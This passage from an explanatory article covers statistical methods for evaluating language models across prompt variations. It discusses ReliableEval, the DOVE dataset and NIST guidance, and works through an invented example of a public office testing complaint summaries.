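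3. Run one fairly cheap reference model on a large number of random variations, for example 100. Then draw many smaller subsets of these and check how far their averages are from the average of all 100. The smallest subset size that stays within the acceptable error is the number of prompts to use.
4. Run every model on that many random variations, and report the mean, the variance and a plot of the scores.

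For the mean, ordinary statistics gives a similar answer. If prompts have a standard deviation of σ and the average should be within ε of the true mean 90% of the time, the evaluator needs about

$$m = \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

prompts. With σ at 3 points, that is 25 prompts for an error of one point and 7 for an error of two.

Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. On GPQA-Diamond, the standard deviation between prompts was about 1.7 points for the steadiest model and 7.1 for the least steady, a 17-fold difference in variance. By the formula, the steadiest model needs about 8 prompts and the least steady about 140. A prompt count based on one reference model can therefore be far too small for another. Lior and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for a larger Llama model, but this may not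 hold for models from other companies.

The recipe also overstates how well large subsets match the average, because they are drawn from the same 100 variations and contain most of the same results. For the least steady model, the recipe would stop at fewer than 70 prompts. If it recommends a number of prompts that is more than about a third of the number of reference runs, the evaluator should do more reference runs or use the formula.

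ReliableEval works with any kind of score and doesn't need a statistical model to predict which answers will be right. But it gives every variation equal weight, so it doesn't account for how often people use each prompt. It also takes more computation than PromptEval, because every model has to be run on the whole benchmark under each chosen prompt.

### Testing these methods on DOVE

Researchers who want to test such shortcuts need complete results to compare them with. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) provides 250 million answers for this purpose. It takes 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varies the option labels (6 kinds), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), the instruction (13), and whether the prompt has five solved examples or none (2). The combinations give 6,552 versions of every question. Producing the data took about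 5,000 hours of GPU time and would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service, even though the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters.

One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, the benchmark of passage endings, ranged from 1% to 99% across prompts. This range is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because one of the option orders puts the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order and could score close to 0% with another.

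The data are more useful for comparing ways to find a good prompt. Taking the prompt with the best observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. Choosing each part of the prompt separately worked better, for example by taking the option labels with the highest average score across all choices for the other parts. Each average draws on far more answers than the score of any one complete prompt, so luck affects it less.

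### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

The US standards institute's guidance on benchmark statistics, NIST AI 800-3, deals mainly with questions rather than prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimating generalized accuracy adds uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

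The same distinction applies to prompts. If an evaluator makes a claim only about ten particular prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error and the term σ<sub>P</sub>²/*m* drops out, but the term stays if the claim is about the prompts users write. A report should state which claim it is making.

NIST proposes estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. Like PromptEval, these describe the chance of a right answer in terms of a language model's ability and a question's difficulty, and they treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and according to its *New Report*, they gave accuracies similar to simple averages but with narrower confidence intervals. These intervals are valid only if the mixed models' extra assumptions hold, and the method offers some ways to check them.

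These statistical models can also separate consistent failures from inconsistent ones. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are valid. Results on each question were more consistent in the table task than in the argument task, and the questions varied more in difficulty. An evaluator could also add a random term for each prompt, much as Messing does.

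### One evaluation from start to finish

This invented example combines these methods. A public office receives thousands of complaints a year about housing, benefits and transport. Its case officers want a language model to summarise them, and each will type their own prompt. The office needs to know how often the summaries will be good enough.

The office wants a typical score, with each prompt weighted by how often it is used, because officers won't search for the best prompt. It counts a summary as successful if it contains every important fact and invents none. It also decides that officers will keep reading the original complaint before they act. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone, so the office would need a stricter test if it later planned to route complaints automatically.

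NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It could help the office decide what to measure, but NIST's announcement of the draft contains no advice on how to word prompts or how many to use. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6, 2026.

During a two-week trial, 60 officers use the model with their agreement, and the office records their requests. It then draws 20 of these at random. Common kinds of request are more likely to be drawn, so a plain average over the 20 already reflects how often officers make each kind. The evaluator removes personal data but keeps spelling mistakes, very short requests and missing details.

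The evaluator draws 460 closed complaints and sets aside 60 of them for the pilot. For each complaint, an officer lists the facts that a summary must contain, such as what happened, when, which department was involved, what the person wants and any deadline. An LLM judge checks each summary against this list and looks for invented facts.

The pilot runs ten of the prompts on the 60 complaints, which produces 600 summaries. Two officers grade 150 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator also tries a second wording of the judge's instructions, and repeats the first as a control. If the judge fails good summaries because they use bullet points, the evaluator corrects it at this stage. The evaluator keeps a request even if it leads to bad summaries, since officers really wrote it.

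**Size.** Suppose the pilot gives a pass rate of about 80%, with standard deviations of 4 points for prompts, 30 for complaints and 26 for the combination of the two. The evaluator compares three designs for the 400 remaining complaints:

| Design | Summaries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt on every complaint | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 5 of the 20 prompts on every complaint | 2,000 | 1.8 points |
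| All 20 prompts on every complaint | 8,000 | 1.8 points |

The second design is the best, because the third costs four times as much and gains almost nothing. The program assigns the prompts so that each one is used with 100 complaints.

Before the final run, the evaluator writes down the prompts, the model version, the settings, the judge's instructions, the main measure, and how to count refusals and unfinished summaries. The evaluator then runs the test once and saves everything. To measure random variation, the program sends 100 of the 2,000 inputs two more times, but only the first answers count towards the score. If the office is comparing two models, both get the same pairs of prompts and complaints, and the evaluator analyses the difference between the models on each pair.

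Say the average pass rate is 81%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 85%. The 20 prompts' observed scores have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, but some of that is noise from testing each prompt on only 100 complaints. After subtracting the noise, the evaluator reports a standard deviation of 4 points. If the true scores roughly follow a bell curve, one prompt in 20 has a pass rate below about 74%. The lowest observed score would exaggerate the problem, so the evaluator should retest that prompt on more complaints before blaming its wording.

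An average also doesn't show how serious the failures are. Leaving out a bus number matters less than leaving out an eviction date. The Princeton researchers recommend reporting how severe failures are and how much results vary between runs, so the officers sort the failed summaries by the harm they could cause.

The office should publish:

- the users and the kind of use that the score describes
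- all 20 prompts, how it obtained them, and any prompts it excluded
- the model version, date, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature and length limit
- the checklists, the judge's model and instructions, and how often the judge agreed with the officers
- the number of prompts, complaints and repeats, and which prompts met which complaints
- the mean with an interval that includes the choice of prompts, the spread between prompts and a low quantile
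- the severity of the failures, with examples
- the result for every summary, so that others can calculate a different average
- any changes to the plan after the final run began

The complaints contain private information, so the office can't release them or the summaries in full. It can publish the pass or fail results under anonymous numbers, add a few invented complaints with the model's real summaries of them, and let an outside auditor read the originals.
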